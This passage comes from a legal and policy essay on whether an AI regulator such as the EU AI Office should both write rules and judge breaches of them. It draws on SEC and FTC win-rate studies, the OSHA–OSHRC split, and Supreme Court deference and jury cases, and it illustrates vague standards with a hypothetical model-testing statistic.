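Counting summary judgments shrinks the gap to about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Treating the SEC's abandoned cases as losses widens it to nine points and makes it statistically significant. Velikonja found no stated reason for abandoning about 20 of these cases but still treated them as losses. The larger gap cannot show that the SEC's judges favored the agency, since no judge decided the abandoned cases. The SEC might persist with weak cases when it has chosen its own forum, or the longer procedure and wider exchange of evidence in court might expose weaknesses sooner.

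The type of case mattered much more to the SEC's success than the forum did. The SEC lost more than 40 percent of contested insider trading cases and almost 30 percent of accounting fraud cases, but less than 10 percent of the rest. It took most of these insider trading and accounting fraud cases to court, which lowered its win rate there. Cases against stockbrokers and investment advisers made up about two-thirds of the decisions by the SEC's own judges, and in both groups the SEC did slightly worse before those judges than in court. It won 88 percent of the stockbroker cases before its own judges and 96 percent in court, although the courts decided only 24 stockbroker cases.

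Velikonja estimated that the odds of an SEC win were 25 percent higher before its own judges, after adjusting for the type of case, whether the defendant was a firm or a person, and any related criminal case. The difference was not statistically significant, and she concluded that the data could neither confirm nor refute the charge of bias. The SEC's own judges ruled against it only 17 times in the period, too few to rule out a moderate bias.

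By contrast, Zaring read five years of the judges' opinions for *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs* and found them unbiased and accountable. Carton (2016) reported that the SEC's inspector general also found no evidence of bias. These reviews are useful checks for open favoritism, but reading a well-reasoned opinion cannot show how an outsider would have decided the same case.

The SEC's commissioners have more to defend than the judges, because they approve the charges and then hear appeals from the judges' decisions. JD Supra describes the SEC's record on these appeals as virtually perfect, but Velikonja's more detailed count shows a more mixed record. In 56 appeals, the commissioners left the result unchanged 29 times, reduced the sanctions 17 times and increased them 10 times. They dismissed charges in three cases, but in four others they punished defendants whom the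 judges had cleared. The commissioners were therefore quite willing to reduce a penalty but seldom concluded that they should not have brought the case.

### Why win rates are weak evidence of bias

A regulator chooses which cases to bring, and it can adjust that choice to the judge it expects. Suppose it charges a company only when it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning. It will bring only cases with strong evidence before an impartial judge, but it can bring weaker cases before a judge who favors it. Its win rate will be 90 percent before both judges, even though the biased judge punishes more innocent companies. Equal win rates therefore do not prove impartiality, and the SEC's insider trading cases showed that unequal rates do not prove bias.

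An agency's high win rate before its own judges is weak evidence that combining prosecution and judging biases the results. At the National Labor Relations Board, which hears complaints of unfair treatment of workers, the two functions have been separate since 1947. A general counsel appointed separately by the President decides which complaints to bring, and the board judges them. Yet the Federalist Society's *What Do the NLRB's Administrative Law Judges' Decisions Tell Us* found that only 10 percent of a recent set of 62 complaints against employers ended in dismissal. That success rate is about the same as the SEC's before its own judges.

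Settlements further weaken the comparison. About three-quarters of the defendants in Velikonja's data eventually settled, and fewer than 4 percent went through a full trial or hearing. If firms settle because they expect to lose before the agency's judge, the effect of the forum will not appear in the judge's decisions.

Helland and Vojta (2023), in *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage*, looked for this effect. They used software to sort SEC cases by how likely the 2010 law was to move them to the agency's own judges, and compared how outcomes changed in the likely and unlikely groups. The law made defendants 30 percentage points more likely to settle, 24 points less likely to pay a monetary penalty, and 36 points more likely to receive another kind of penalty. The forum therefore affects how cases end, but the results do not fit the simple explanation that agencies use friendly judges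 to extract larger fines. Defendants may have settled because they feared the SEC's judges, because the SEC offered better terms, or because a faster process gave both sides reason to settle quickly.

A convincing test would randomly assign similar cases to the two kinds of judge, which no American agency has done. In *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies*, Posner (1972) asked whether combining prosecution with adjudication "contaminates" the adjudication, and he started from a model of how an agency divides its attention among cases. Any serious answer has to start with such a model, because judges see only the cases that the agency chose to pursue and the accused party chose to contest.

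### The Federal Trade Commission as judge of its own complaints

The FTC is a clear example of the problem. Its commissioners vote to bring a complaint, an administrative law judge holds a trial, and the commissioners then decide any appeal without having to defer to the judge on the facts or the law. Joshua Wright, a commissioner until August 2015, wrote in Forbes in March 2016 that the FTC had ruled for itself in every case for three decades. Balto (2013) had earlier found that the commission had not cleared a single company in its administrative cases in 18 years.

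Maureen Ohlhausen, then a sitting commissioner, replied with *Administrative Litigation at the FTC*, a study of 145 cases that the commission decided between January 1977 and July 2016. She found that the commission had dismissed 29 percent of the cases in which it reached a decision on liability. More than half of these dismissals were on the merits, meaning that the FTC's lawyers had failed to prove a violation. The rest had other causes, such as a change in the law. In competition cases, the commission dismissed 40 percent.

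Wright's claim about three decades is false, since by her figures the commission dismissed 11 cases in that time, five of them on the merits. But the last of those five was in 1995. For the two decades after that, Wright and Balto were essentially right that the commission never decided, after fully reviewing the evidence, that its own complaint was wrong.

Ohlhausen's explanation is that the commission chose its cases better. It decided only 12 in the last decade she studied, compared with dozens in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Courts affirmed half of its appealed liability decisions from the first two decades, two-thirds of those from the next, and all eight from the last. If the commissioners had been condemning innocent companies, the courts would probably have reversed them more often.

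This is a reasonable inference, but it is weaker than it seems, because appeals courts uphold the FTC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Law & Liberty's *Combining Executive and Judicial Power* argues that courts this deferential will correct only the worst decisions. A perfect record on appeal shows that the commission's conclusions were defensible, but an impartial decider might have reached different ones.

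The commission's treatment of its own judges gives more reason for suspicion. Over the whole period, it overturned 19 of the 35 decisions in which a judge had dismissed the case, or 54 percent. When a judge had found a violation, it dismissed only 11 of 95 cases, or 12 percent. A neutral commission could have produced the same pattern if the judges more often erred by being too lenient. But the courts upheld only 43 percent of the decisions in which the commission overruled a judge to impose liability, compared with 64 percent of those in which commission and judge had agreed. Only 14 of the cases in which the commission overruled a judge to impose liability reached the courts, so this difference could be due to chance.

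Ohlhausen also tested whether commissioners defend their own earlier votes. In 72 percent of the cases, the majority that voted for the complaint had broken up by the time of the final decision. If personal commitment caused bias, the new majorities should have dismissed more often. They dismissed slightly less often, in 27 percent of cases compared with 33 percent for unchanged majorities. Part of the reason is that quick dismissals, for example after a new law made a case pointless, tended to come while the original commissioners were still in office. Unchanged majorities also decided only about 40 cases, so the six-point gap means little.

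Durkin (2013), in *Rates of Dismissal in FTC Competition Cases*, found a difference in the opposite direction. The commission was 1.6 times as likely to dismiss a competition case if control had passed from one political party to the other since the complaint, though the difference had faded by the 1980s. Together, the two studies hint that new commissioners matter mainly when they disagree with the policy behind a case. A new commissioner from the same party still works with the same staff and has the same institutional reputation to protect.

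American agencies may produce less evidence of this kind. In 2024 the Supreme Court restricted the SEC's use of its own judges to impose fines for fraud, and an appeals court later applied that ruling to an FTC order over advertisements for "free" tax software (Jones, 2026).

### Landis's case for combination

The classic defense of combining the functions is James Landis's *The Administrative Process* (1938). Landis, who had served on the FTC and chaired the SEC, thought the traditional division of government into legislature, executive and courts was inadequate for modern industry. A regulator is responsible for how a whole industry works, while a court decides only the disputes brought to it. Landis compared the regulator's task to running a business, where planning, operations and the judging of results would not be split among three rival bodies. He thought that separate staff inside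 the agency, professional standards and review by the courts adequately answered the objection to prosecutors acting as judges.

His best-known argument is about expertise, which he thought came only from working on one subject full time, year after year. Ohlhausen gives a modern example. American competition authorities lost seven hospital merger challenges in a row in federal court. The FTC then studied completed mergers and found that hospitals competed over smaller areas than people had assumed. It challenged one of those mergers before its own judge, won, and set out its new analysis in the decision. It went on to win every health care merger case until May 2016. If the FTC could only have brought cases before general judges, who had already rejected its position seven times, it might have taken much longer to change the law.

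Wright doubted that expertise leads to better decisions. In a 2015 speech, *Judging Antitrust*, he concluded that expert agencies seem to do worse than generalist judges at deciding competition cases. With Angela Diveley, he had found that appeals courts reversed 20 percent of the FTC's competition decisions but only 5 percent of those by federal trial judges. Ohlhausen replied that their data, which ran from 1976 to 2010, included the FTC's worst decades, and that the FTC and the judges may have decided very different cases. Her second objection, which also makes win rates poor evidence of bias, applies equally here, and neither side has shown whether agencies or judges decide better.

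A more basic problem with the argument from expertise is that testing a frontier AI model and judging a dispute about the test require different skills. A tribunal does not need its own model testers if it can question the regulator's and the developer's experts. The scarcity of experts is therefore a good reason not to split the few dozen specialists in the Commission's AI Office between two agencies, but a weaker reason to let those specialists, or their superiors, decide whether their own work was sound.

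Landis's followers also argue that enforcement improves the rules. They say that someone who has watched testers get past a model's filters will write a better rule about filters than someone who has only read about it. This seems right, and it counts against putting evaluators in an institution whose staff rarely talk to the rule-writers. But rule-writers can learn from enforcement without judging cases. OSHA learns from every inspection and complaint, although a separate commission decides the cases. It does lose the chance to announce new policy when deciding a case, as the FTC did with hospitals.

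Consistency is a related concern, because a regulator and a separate tribunal may interpret the same law differently. In 2015 the SEC said it might bring cases with unsettled legal questions before its own judges, because a decision by the commissioners could help develop the law. According to Velikonja, former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest argued in *Fair or Foul* (2016) that this was an attempt to control how courts interpret securities law. A uniform interpretation helps firms plan, but it is also the regulator's own interpretation, adopted in a case it wants to win.

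A regulator can pursue a consistent policy without judging its own cases, as the FTC showed in the drug industry. In 2003 it ruled that a drug maker had broken the law by paying rivals to delay cheaper versions of its product. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2005, but the FTC kept challenging such deals. It brought one of these challenges in an ordinary federal court instead of deciding the case itself. The FTC won that case at the Supreme Court in 2013, when the Court rejected the appeals court's test and accepted that these payments can be illegal.

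Combining the functions should also be faster, because the decider already understands the subject and the case doesn't have to be transferred to another body. The difference is modest at the SEC, where Velikonja found that the agency's own judges took a median of 632 days to decide a contested case, compared with 767 days in court. Either wait is very long for an AI developer that replaces its models every few months. The regulator needs a power to restrict a dangerous model quickly and temporarily, and a legislature can grant that power without also letting the regulator make the final decision on guilt.

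Faster proceedings can make the bias problem worse. Balto pointed out that people had worried less about the FTC when its cases moved slowly, because new commissioners often arrived before the final decision. Of the cases filed from 1967 to 1976, 92 percent were decided by a different majority from the one that had voted for the complaint. After the FTC sped up its procedures, the same majority usually did both.

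The last argument for combining the functions is that voters and legislators can hold a single body responsible. If a dangerous model slips through a divided system, the rule-writer can blame the tester, and the tester can blame the tribunal. This is a real drawback, particularly for a regulator whose main job is preventing a disaster. But Wils and Elman also worried about the pressure to answer for results. Officials who must defend their record before a parliament have a reason to want convictions, even when they sit as judges. Accountability is therefore a better argument for putting one body in charge of rules, testing and charges than for letting it decide the cases.

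Landis later lost some of his confidence. In a 1960 report to President-elect Kennedy, he criticized the agencies for long delays and for failing to develop clear policies. Combining functions had not guaranteed the speed and coherence he had expected in 1938, though his complaints do not prove that dividing the agencies would have helped.

### Whether the problem is rule-writing or judging one's own accusation

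The SEC and FTC figures cannot show that writing rules biases decisions. The SEC cases that went to court and those that went to the agency's own judges differed only in who judged them. In both groups, the SEC had written many of the rules and had investigated and charged the defendants. Any bias from having written the rules would already have affected its choice of whom to charge, and so would be present in both groups.

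The reasons for distrusting a prosecutor who acts as judge do not easily apply to a rule-writer. Law & Liberty bases its objection on the old principle that nobody should be a judge in their own case, but a body that writes a general rule has no case of its own until it accuses someone. Rotunda discusses a distinction by the legal scholar Kenneth Davis that supports this point. Davis separated general facts about an industry, on which an agency may reasonably hold views in advance, from facts about who did what and why. An official can believe that AI models in general are easy to misuse and still judge fairly whether one company tested its model properly. That is much harder after signing a document that accuses the company of negligence. Rotunda thought Davis drew the line too neatly, because an official deeply involved in an investigation may be biased about either kind of fact.

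American courts also tolerate strong opinions in people who write rules. In 1978, a federal judge disqualified the FTC's chairman from helping to write rules on children's advertising because he appeared to have made up his mind. Rabkin called the ruling a milestone of sorts in *Rulemaking, Bias, and the Dues of Due Process at the FTC*. An appeals court reversed it the following year.

Having the same institution write a rule and judge compliance with it becomes a problem when the rule is unclear, as with the word "adequate" in the disputed test. An institution that has published guidance on the word has an interest in upholding that guidance when it reaches a verdict, even if its officials have no view of the company. It may also have less reason to write clearly if it expects to settle the meaning later in its own favor.

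The case for separation is therefore narrower than its supporters often claim. It is well established that people defend positions they have taken, and officials who charge a company have taken one. The evidence that this distorts verdicts is suggestive at the FTC and weak at the SEC, and nobody has shown that separate tribunals make fewer mistakes. A legislature might still reasonably choose a separate tribunal as a precaution, because it could keep most of what Landis wanted from a combined agency. Expertise, feedback and coherent policy depend mostly on the same body writing rules, seeing test results and bringing cases, and much less on that body also deciding who is guilty.

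Taking away the European Commission's power to issue guidelines and its role in the Code of Practice would therefore do little about the bias that Wils described, because the officials who accuse a developer would still work for the institution that finds the breach and sets the fine. Moving those final decisions to a tribunal would address the bias directly, and the AI Office could still use what it learns from tests to improve the rules. In either case, the testers would need to be somewhat separate from whoever decides the case, because an institution can publicly commit itself to a conclusion before it hears the accused person's appeal, as the aviation board's report on the pilot shows.

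## Who decides what an unclear rule requires

Anyone with the test results can apply a precise limit, but whoever applies a vague rule must first decide what it requires, which means writing a small part of the rule. A separate tester, or a tribunal that took over the final decision, must therefore either settle the meaning itself or accept the rule-writer's interpretation.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains both clear and unclear rules. A developer that signs the Code promises to give the AI Office its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, within five business days of confirming it. It must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months. An official can check these deadlines by comparing dates. But the framework must also be "state-of-the-art," and its purpose is to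 ensure that the systemic risks from the developer's models are "acceptable." Two competent officials could read the same framework and disagree about whether either word applies.

Under the Code, the developer must describe and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office then judges whether those criteria are good enough. Signatories also accept that the chapter must be interpreted "in accordance with any AI Office guidance" on the AI Act. The office can therefore change what "acceptable" means for them by publishing new guidance, without amending the Code.

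METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how hard it is to know what satisfies these standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based the example mainly on the Code's safety chapter but warned that it did not believe the framework was state-of-the-art.

There are good reasons to write rules this way. A list of required tests could be out of date within months, and the Code cites the pace of AI development as a reason to interpret the chapter according to its purpose. The Code also aims to leave room for developers to use more efficient methods that work equally well. If a rule sets a fixed limit, a company can train its model to score just below that limit on a known test without making the model any safer.

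### Eighteen successes in 200 attempts

Suppose evaluators ask a model 200 times to write a program that breaks into a practice network, and it succeeds 18 times, or 9 percent of the time. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, so the evaluators also report a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 14 percent. If they repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

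Suppose the rule-writer had required in advance that models succeed in less than 10 percent of attempts. The model passes if the rule refers to the estimate, which is 9 percent, but fails if it refers to the upper end of the interval, which is above 10 percent. To pass under the second reading, the model would have needed 11 or fewer successes. The rule might instead require the regulator to prove that the model exceeds the limit. The lower end of the interval would then have to be above 10 percent, which takes about 30 successes. For any result from 12 to 28 successes, the data do not show whether the model is above or below the limit, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

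A statistician can calculate the interval, but the data don't determine which end should count. That choice depends on how many safe models a society is willing to hold back to stop a dangerous one. It also affects how much testing is needed. If the model kept succeeding 9 percent of the time, evaluators would need more than 3,000 attempts to bring the upper end below 10 percent. The confidence level matters too, since a model with 12 successes would pass under a 90 percent interval and fail under a 95 percent one.

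If the rule requires only "acceptable" risk, someone has to choose the limit after seeing the result. An evaluator who calls the risk unacceptable has decided that 9 percent is too high. If the evaluator doesn't make that judgment, whoever decides on the fine must make it. Other developers will then treat 9 percent as too high, although nobody published that limit or invited comments on it.

The 9 percent figure is also ambiguous. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 10 times has a 61 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether "acceptable" refers to a single attempt or to a persistent attacker depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. The table sorts the choices in this example.

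| Question | Kind of decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 200 programs broke into the network? | Measurement | Anyone with the records can check |
| What is the 95 percent interval? | Measurement | It follows from the data and a standard formula |
| How hard should evaluators try to defeat the filters? | Both | Evaluators know what is possible, but the rule must identify the attacker that matters |
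| Does a program count if a person had to fix one line? | Both | The answer depends on how much skill the rule assumes an attacker has |
| Is the limit 10 percent, and is it per attempt or per attacker? | Rule-writing | It sets how much danger is tolerable |
| Must the estimate or the upper end be below the limit? | Rule-writing | It decides who bears the risk of error |

An evaluator can answer the first two questions without the rule-writer's help. The middle two are mostly matters of measurement once the rule-writer has described the attacker, for example as a skilled programmer with a week to spend and no inside knowledge of the model. The evaluator can then decide how best to imitate that person. But an evaluator who answers the last two questions is writing rules, even if the contract calls the work something else.

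The Code settles some of this by requiring developers to define their levels of risk beforehand and in measurable terms, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. But each developer proposes its own levels, and the Code does not specify the size of the margin, so the AI Office would still have to decide whether an interval reaching 14 percent was good enough.

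### Split enforcement and the leaking respirators

The best real test of whether a separate tribunal makes sanctioning independent of rule-writing is the American split between the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC). In 1970 the House of Representatives passed a version of the bill behind this split that would have gone further by moving rule-writing from the department to a third body, an independent standards board. The Senate wanted one body to write the rules and see how they worked in practice, so that Congress could hold it responsible for the results.

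Congress did not specify whose interpretation should prevail if OSHA and the commission disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Martin, Secretary of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991). An OSHA inspector had found that CF&I Steel Corporation gave 28 workers respirators that failed a test of how tightly they fit. Some of the workers were breathing more cancer-causing coke-oven emissions than the standard allowed. The inspector imposed a $10,000 penalty under a provision that required a "respiratory protection program."

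The dispute was about whether such a program includes ensuring that each respirator fits. One of the commission's judges sided with OSHA, but the commissioners threw out the citation. They thought the provision only required employers to train workers to use respirators. A separate provision required a proper fit, and OSHA's interpretation would have made it redundant. According to the commission, the inspector had acknowledged that he might have cited the wrong provision.

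An appeals court found the wording ambiguous and accepted the commission's interpretation because it was reasonable, without asking whether OSHA's was reasonable too. Six other appeals courts had already split evenly on which body to follow. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that if an OSHA rule is ambiguous and both interpretations are reasonable, courts must defer to the Labor Department's.

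The Court reasoned that the body that writes a standard is better placed to know its purpose. OSHA also sees many more workplaces than the commission, which hears only the cases that employers contest. If the commission could choose its own interpretation, two bodies would be making policy, and Congress had wanted to hold one responsible. The Court concluded that the commission should find the facts, apply the standard to them, and reject OSHA's interpretation only if it was unreasonable or did not fit the text.

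CF&I objected that Congress had created the commission to protect employers from biased prosecutors, and that a prosecutor's interpretation of an unclear rule could easily be biased. The Court called this concern important but overstated, because the commission and the courts could still reject an unreasonable interpretation. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because an ambiguous rule often has more than one reasonable interpretation, and a prosecutor who chooses among them after seeing the evidence can choose the one that makes the company guilty.

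The ruling allows OSHA to announce an interpretation for the first time when it accuses an employer of a violation. The Court added that this might bear on whether the employer had adequate notice and whether the interpretation was reasonable. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether OSHA's interpretation of the respirator rule was reasonable. An internal OSHA memo, *Favorable Supreme Court Decision* (1991), overstated the result by telling a regional office that the Court had upheld the violation and the penalty.

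Five years earlier, ACUS had recommended much the same deference, but it could not determine from its study whether split enforcement was fairer than combining the functions, and it took no position on which was preferable. It blamed Congress's silence for needless conflicts between OSHA and the commission, which a similar law on mine safety had largely avoided. It also wanted rule-writing agencies to tell the public in advance, as far as practical, how they interpret their rules and plan to enforce them. The agency would still decide what its rules mean, but it would be harder for it to surprise a company.

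A separate tribunal still has some control, because it decides whether a rule is unclear. In a 1995 case reproduced in OSHA's *General Motors Corporation*, the commission acknowledged that it had to follow the Labor Department's reasonable interpretation of unclear language. But the standard covered machines that might start "unexpectedly" during repairs, and General Motors' machines gave workers enough warning to move away. The commission found the wording clear and ruled for the company. After that, OSHA could get the rule it wanted only by openly amending the standard. It later proposed deleting the word "unexpected", then dropped the proposal in 2019.

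### A tribunal without enough members

A separate tribunal also needs enough members to decide cases. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) has three seats, which the President fills with the Senate's consent, and it needs two members to act. It has had vacancies since 2021 and was down to one member by April 2023. The Biden administration nominated two more, but the Senate ended its 2024 session without confirming them, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025). The last member retired in April 2025. Jonathan Snare, a former Labor Department official, joined that November, but the commission still cannot decide cases because he is its only member.

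The table, based on OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026), shows what happened to the cases awaiting the commissioners. Fiscal years end on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Cases resolved | Cases pending at year's end | Average age of pending cases | Share over two years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 20 | 12 months | 18% |
| 2024 | 0 | 32 | 16 months | 22% |
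| 2025 | 1 | 33 | 26 months | 59% |

The one case resolved in 2025 ended in a settlement. The commission's judges, who hear cases first, kept working, so most employers would not have noticed the empty seats. The judges closed 1,753 cases that year, only 23 of them after a hearing.

The employers who did notice could wait years for a final decision. A judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless a commissioner selects it for review. Once it is final, the employer can go to a federal appeals court. Ogletree's *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues* explains that one commissioner can select a case, but it takes two to decide it. A lone commissioner can therefore keep a case from reaching a court indefinitely. OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that a case against Midvale Paper Box Company had been before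 the commissioners since October 2021.

OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026) shows that the commission had 36 cases pending that month and resolved none. Snare was still the only member in April, and by August the commission had not announced a second. OSHRC's *Latest News Information* (2026) lists four more cases selected for review between October 15 and November 24, but no decision by the commissioners on the merits.

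Delay can leave workers exposed to a hazard, because an employer that contests a citation in good faith need not fix the hazard until the case is over. It can also leave a wrongly accused employer waiting years to clear its name. Unclear rules stay unclear too, because a judge's unreviewed decision does not bind judges in later cases the way the commissioners' decisions do. In the meantime, inspectors use OSHA's interpretation.

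The same thing could happen to an AI tribunal, and a president who dislikes its decisions could deliberately cause it. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired a member of the separate commission that hears mine-safety cases. That commission was due to lose its quorum in August, when two other members' terms expired, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). A legislature could reduce this risk by letting members stay until their replacements arrive, or by sending a case to an ordinary court if the tribunal misses a deadline.

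### Whether deference rewards vague rules

John Manning, an American legal scholar, argued in a 1996 article in the *Columbia Law Review* that the kind of deference OSHA won encourages agencies to write vague rules. When Congress writes a vague statute, it gives up some control to the agency or court that interprets it, so it has a reason to be clear. When an agency writes a vague rule and courts defer to its interpretation, the agency keeps control, and so it "can grant itself power and flexibility by promulgating vague rules" (Kovvali 2013). Manning wanted judges to interpret agency rules themselves and to follow the agency only as far as its reasoning persuaded them.

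An AI regulator would face this temptation in choosing between a rule that requires "acceptable" risk and one that sets a 10 percent limit on successful attacks. If it proposes 10 percent, developers will argue that the limit is too low, and safety groups will ask why it tolerates any successful attacks. If someone later uses a model that scored 8 percent to attack a hospital, the regulator will look foolish. The regulator can avoid these criticisms by writing "acceptable" and still decide what the word means when a test finds 18 successful attacks in 200 attempts.

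Agencies also have reasons to be clear. Companies find it easier to obey a rule they understand, which matters to a regulator with few inspectors. A vague rule also lets the next administration reinterpret it, so officials who want their policy to last have reason to write it precisely. Kovvali argued that Manning's objection applies only in some cases, because only some statutes let an agency both make law and interpret it. The legal scholar Daniel Walters tested whether deference leads agencies to write vaguer rules by comparing federal rules written before and after *Auer v. Robbins*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision that strengthened this kind of deference. He found no sign that the decision had this effect.

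Walters's result weakens the claim that agencies write vague rules on purpose, but a rule-writer can benefit from vagueness it didn't plan. Outside experts wrote the EU Code, and they probably chose "acceptable" because nobody knew the right number. The AI Office will still be the first to decide what the word means.

### What Kisor and Loper Bright changed

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court reconsidered whether judges should defer to agencies' interpretations of their own rules. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits for past years, and his claim depended on the meaning of the word "relevant" in a Department of Veterans Affairs rule. The Court voted five to four to keep deference but restricted it. Judges must first use all the ordinary methods of interpretation to decide whether the rule is really ambiguous. If it is, they defer only to a reasonable interpretation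 that is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment. An interpretation invented for a lawsuit, or one that unfairly surprises the people it affects, does not qualify.

Larkin (2020) called *Kisor* "an inconclusive battle" in a longer war over deference, and expected the Court to take up further questions soon. One was whether courts should defer to an agency's interpretation in a criminal prosecution. The same doubt applies to large fines, because controlling what a rule means lets a regulator determine whom it can punish.

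CF&I might well have won its respirator case under *Kisor*. The commission had rejected a reading that would have made another provision redundant, which is an ordinary method of interpretation, and a court doing the same might have found no ambiguity left. OSHA would also have had to show that announcing its interpretation in a citation was not an unfair surprise. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it first announced in the charge that the upper end of the interval had to be below 10 percent.

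In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view. The decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Herring fishing companies had brought the case to challenge a rule that made them pay for the observers the government placed on their boats, a requirement the statute did not clearly authorize.

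After *Loper Bright*, a rule-writer can still control meaning in two ways. First, Congress can give an agency discretion, and the Court said that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" may do this. If an AI statute told a regulator to define "adequate safeguards," judges would mainly check that its definition stayed within the power Congress had granted. Second, courts can still defer to an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous rules, because *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*. An agency could therefore issue a vague definition and decide later what it means, although *Kisor* makes the second step harder.

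Both decisions moved control from rule-writers to judges, who are unlikely to know much about testing AI models. A judge who refuses to defer to the regulator on the word "acceptable" must decide whether 9 percent is too high, and so completes the rule. Independence from the rule-writer then means losing some of the expertise that persuaded the Court to favor OSHA in 1991. A legislature can avoid part of this loss by having the regulator set the limit and the statistical test before anyone tests a model, which leaves the tribunal with questions of fact.

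Some rules will still be unclear, and a court can then accept the rule-writer's interpretation without letting it punish past conduct. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but canceled the agency's $25,000 fine against General Electric, because the company could not have known that interpretation in advance. An AI tribunal could do the same with the 18 successes in 200. It could accept the regulator's view that the upper end must be below 10 percent and order the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards, but refuse to fine it for exceeding a limit that nobody had announced.

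## What courts demand and how financial regulators separate staff

A legislature that set up such a tribunal would be doing more than the law requires. Courts in the United States and Europe let one institution investigate a company, accuse it and make the first decision on its guilt, as long as the staff who built the case stayed out of the decision or the company can later get a new hearing in court.

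### The American barrier between staff

The basic American rule, in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, bars investigators and prosecutors from helping to decide their own case or any factually related one, although they may appear openly as witnesses or lawyers. They also may not supervise the official who presides at the hearing. An evaluator who tested a model for an AI regulator's case could testify about the test, but could not privately explain to the judge why the developer's objections were wrong.

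The barrier has large gaps. It applies only when another statute requires a formal hearing on the record. It does not cover applications for an initial license. If Congress required developers to get a license before releasing a model, the staff who tested the model could therefore also advise on whether to grant the license, unless Congress prohibited this. The barrier also exempts the agency's head or board members, who may approve a charge and later decide the case.

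The Constitution generally allows the same agency to investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, and planned to decide at a hearing whether to suspend his license. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this. It presumed that board members are honest and can change their minds when they hear the evidence, much as a judge may approve an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. Anyone alleging bias must overcome that presumption with specific facts, such as a board member's financial interest in the outcome.

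Forty-one years later, the Court was stricter with a judge who had once been a prosecutor. In 1986 Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved a request to seek the death penalty for Terrance Williams. In 2014 Castille, by then chief justice of Pennsylvania, joined a ruling that reinstated Williams's death sentence. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held, five to three, that Castille should have stepped aside. It set aside the ruling even though almost three decades had passed and his vote had not decided the case.

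*Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams* should apply instead of *Withrow* to any agency head who played a meaningful part in bringing a case, including by voting for the charges. The argument is hard to dismiss, because a commissioner who voted to charge a company last year is closer to the case than Castille was. But *Williams* concerned a court and a death sentence, and did not address agencies. A vote that there is reason to believe a company broke the law also resembles the preliminary finding that *Withrow* accepted, and *Withrow* remains the governing precedent for agencies.

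If courts accepted the argument, the commissioners who voted for a charge at the SEC could usually sit out the appeal, because the commission's membership changes often and its quorum rules are flexible. An AI regulator with a single director could not do this, because nobody of equal rank would be left to decide the appeal.

### Juries and fines

The Supreme Court has been much stricter about juries than about bias. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil suits of the kind common-law courts traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the SEC could not fine a hedge fund manager for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court based its decision mainly on the remedy. A civil penalty punishes instead of restoring what someone lost, and in the past only courts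 with juries imposed such penalties. The Court has an exception for "public rights," which covers matters such as immigration and patents, but it refused to extend it to fraud.

Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines. The Court removed part of that threat on June 4, 2026, in a case about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes rules for telephone companies and penalizes those that break them. In 2024 the FCC had ordered four mobile carriers to pay a total of about $196 million for how they handled customers' location data. The carriers paid, then argued on appeal that they should have had a jury.

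The Court ruled against the carriers, eight to one, because an FCC penalty order is not binding. A carrier may refuse to pay. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and it must prove the case from the beginning in a trial where the FCC's findings have no effect. Until the government wins, no interest accrues and the FCC may not hold the unpaid penalty against the carrier in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties by garnishing wages.

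According to the Congressional Research Service, one appeals court had objected that such a trial would come too late, after the FCC had decided guilt and punishment without a jury. The Supreme Court answered that a jury may come late as long as it comes before anything is final. This is persuasive as law, but the carriers had a practical point that no company wants to defy its main regulator and wait years for a trial. The Court compared their choice to that of a criminal defendant who pleads guilty to avoid a trial, which shows that the pressure is lawful but hardly that it is small. An AI developer that expects to need the regulator's goodwill for its next model would feel the same pressure.

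Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about juries but would have returned the carriers' money. According to the Federalist Society, he pointed out that the orders had demanded payment within 30 days and that courts hearing the government's enforcement suits had routinely refused to consider the whole case afresh. The carriers therefore had good reason to think the trial they were giving up would not have been a full one.

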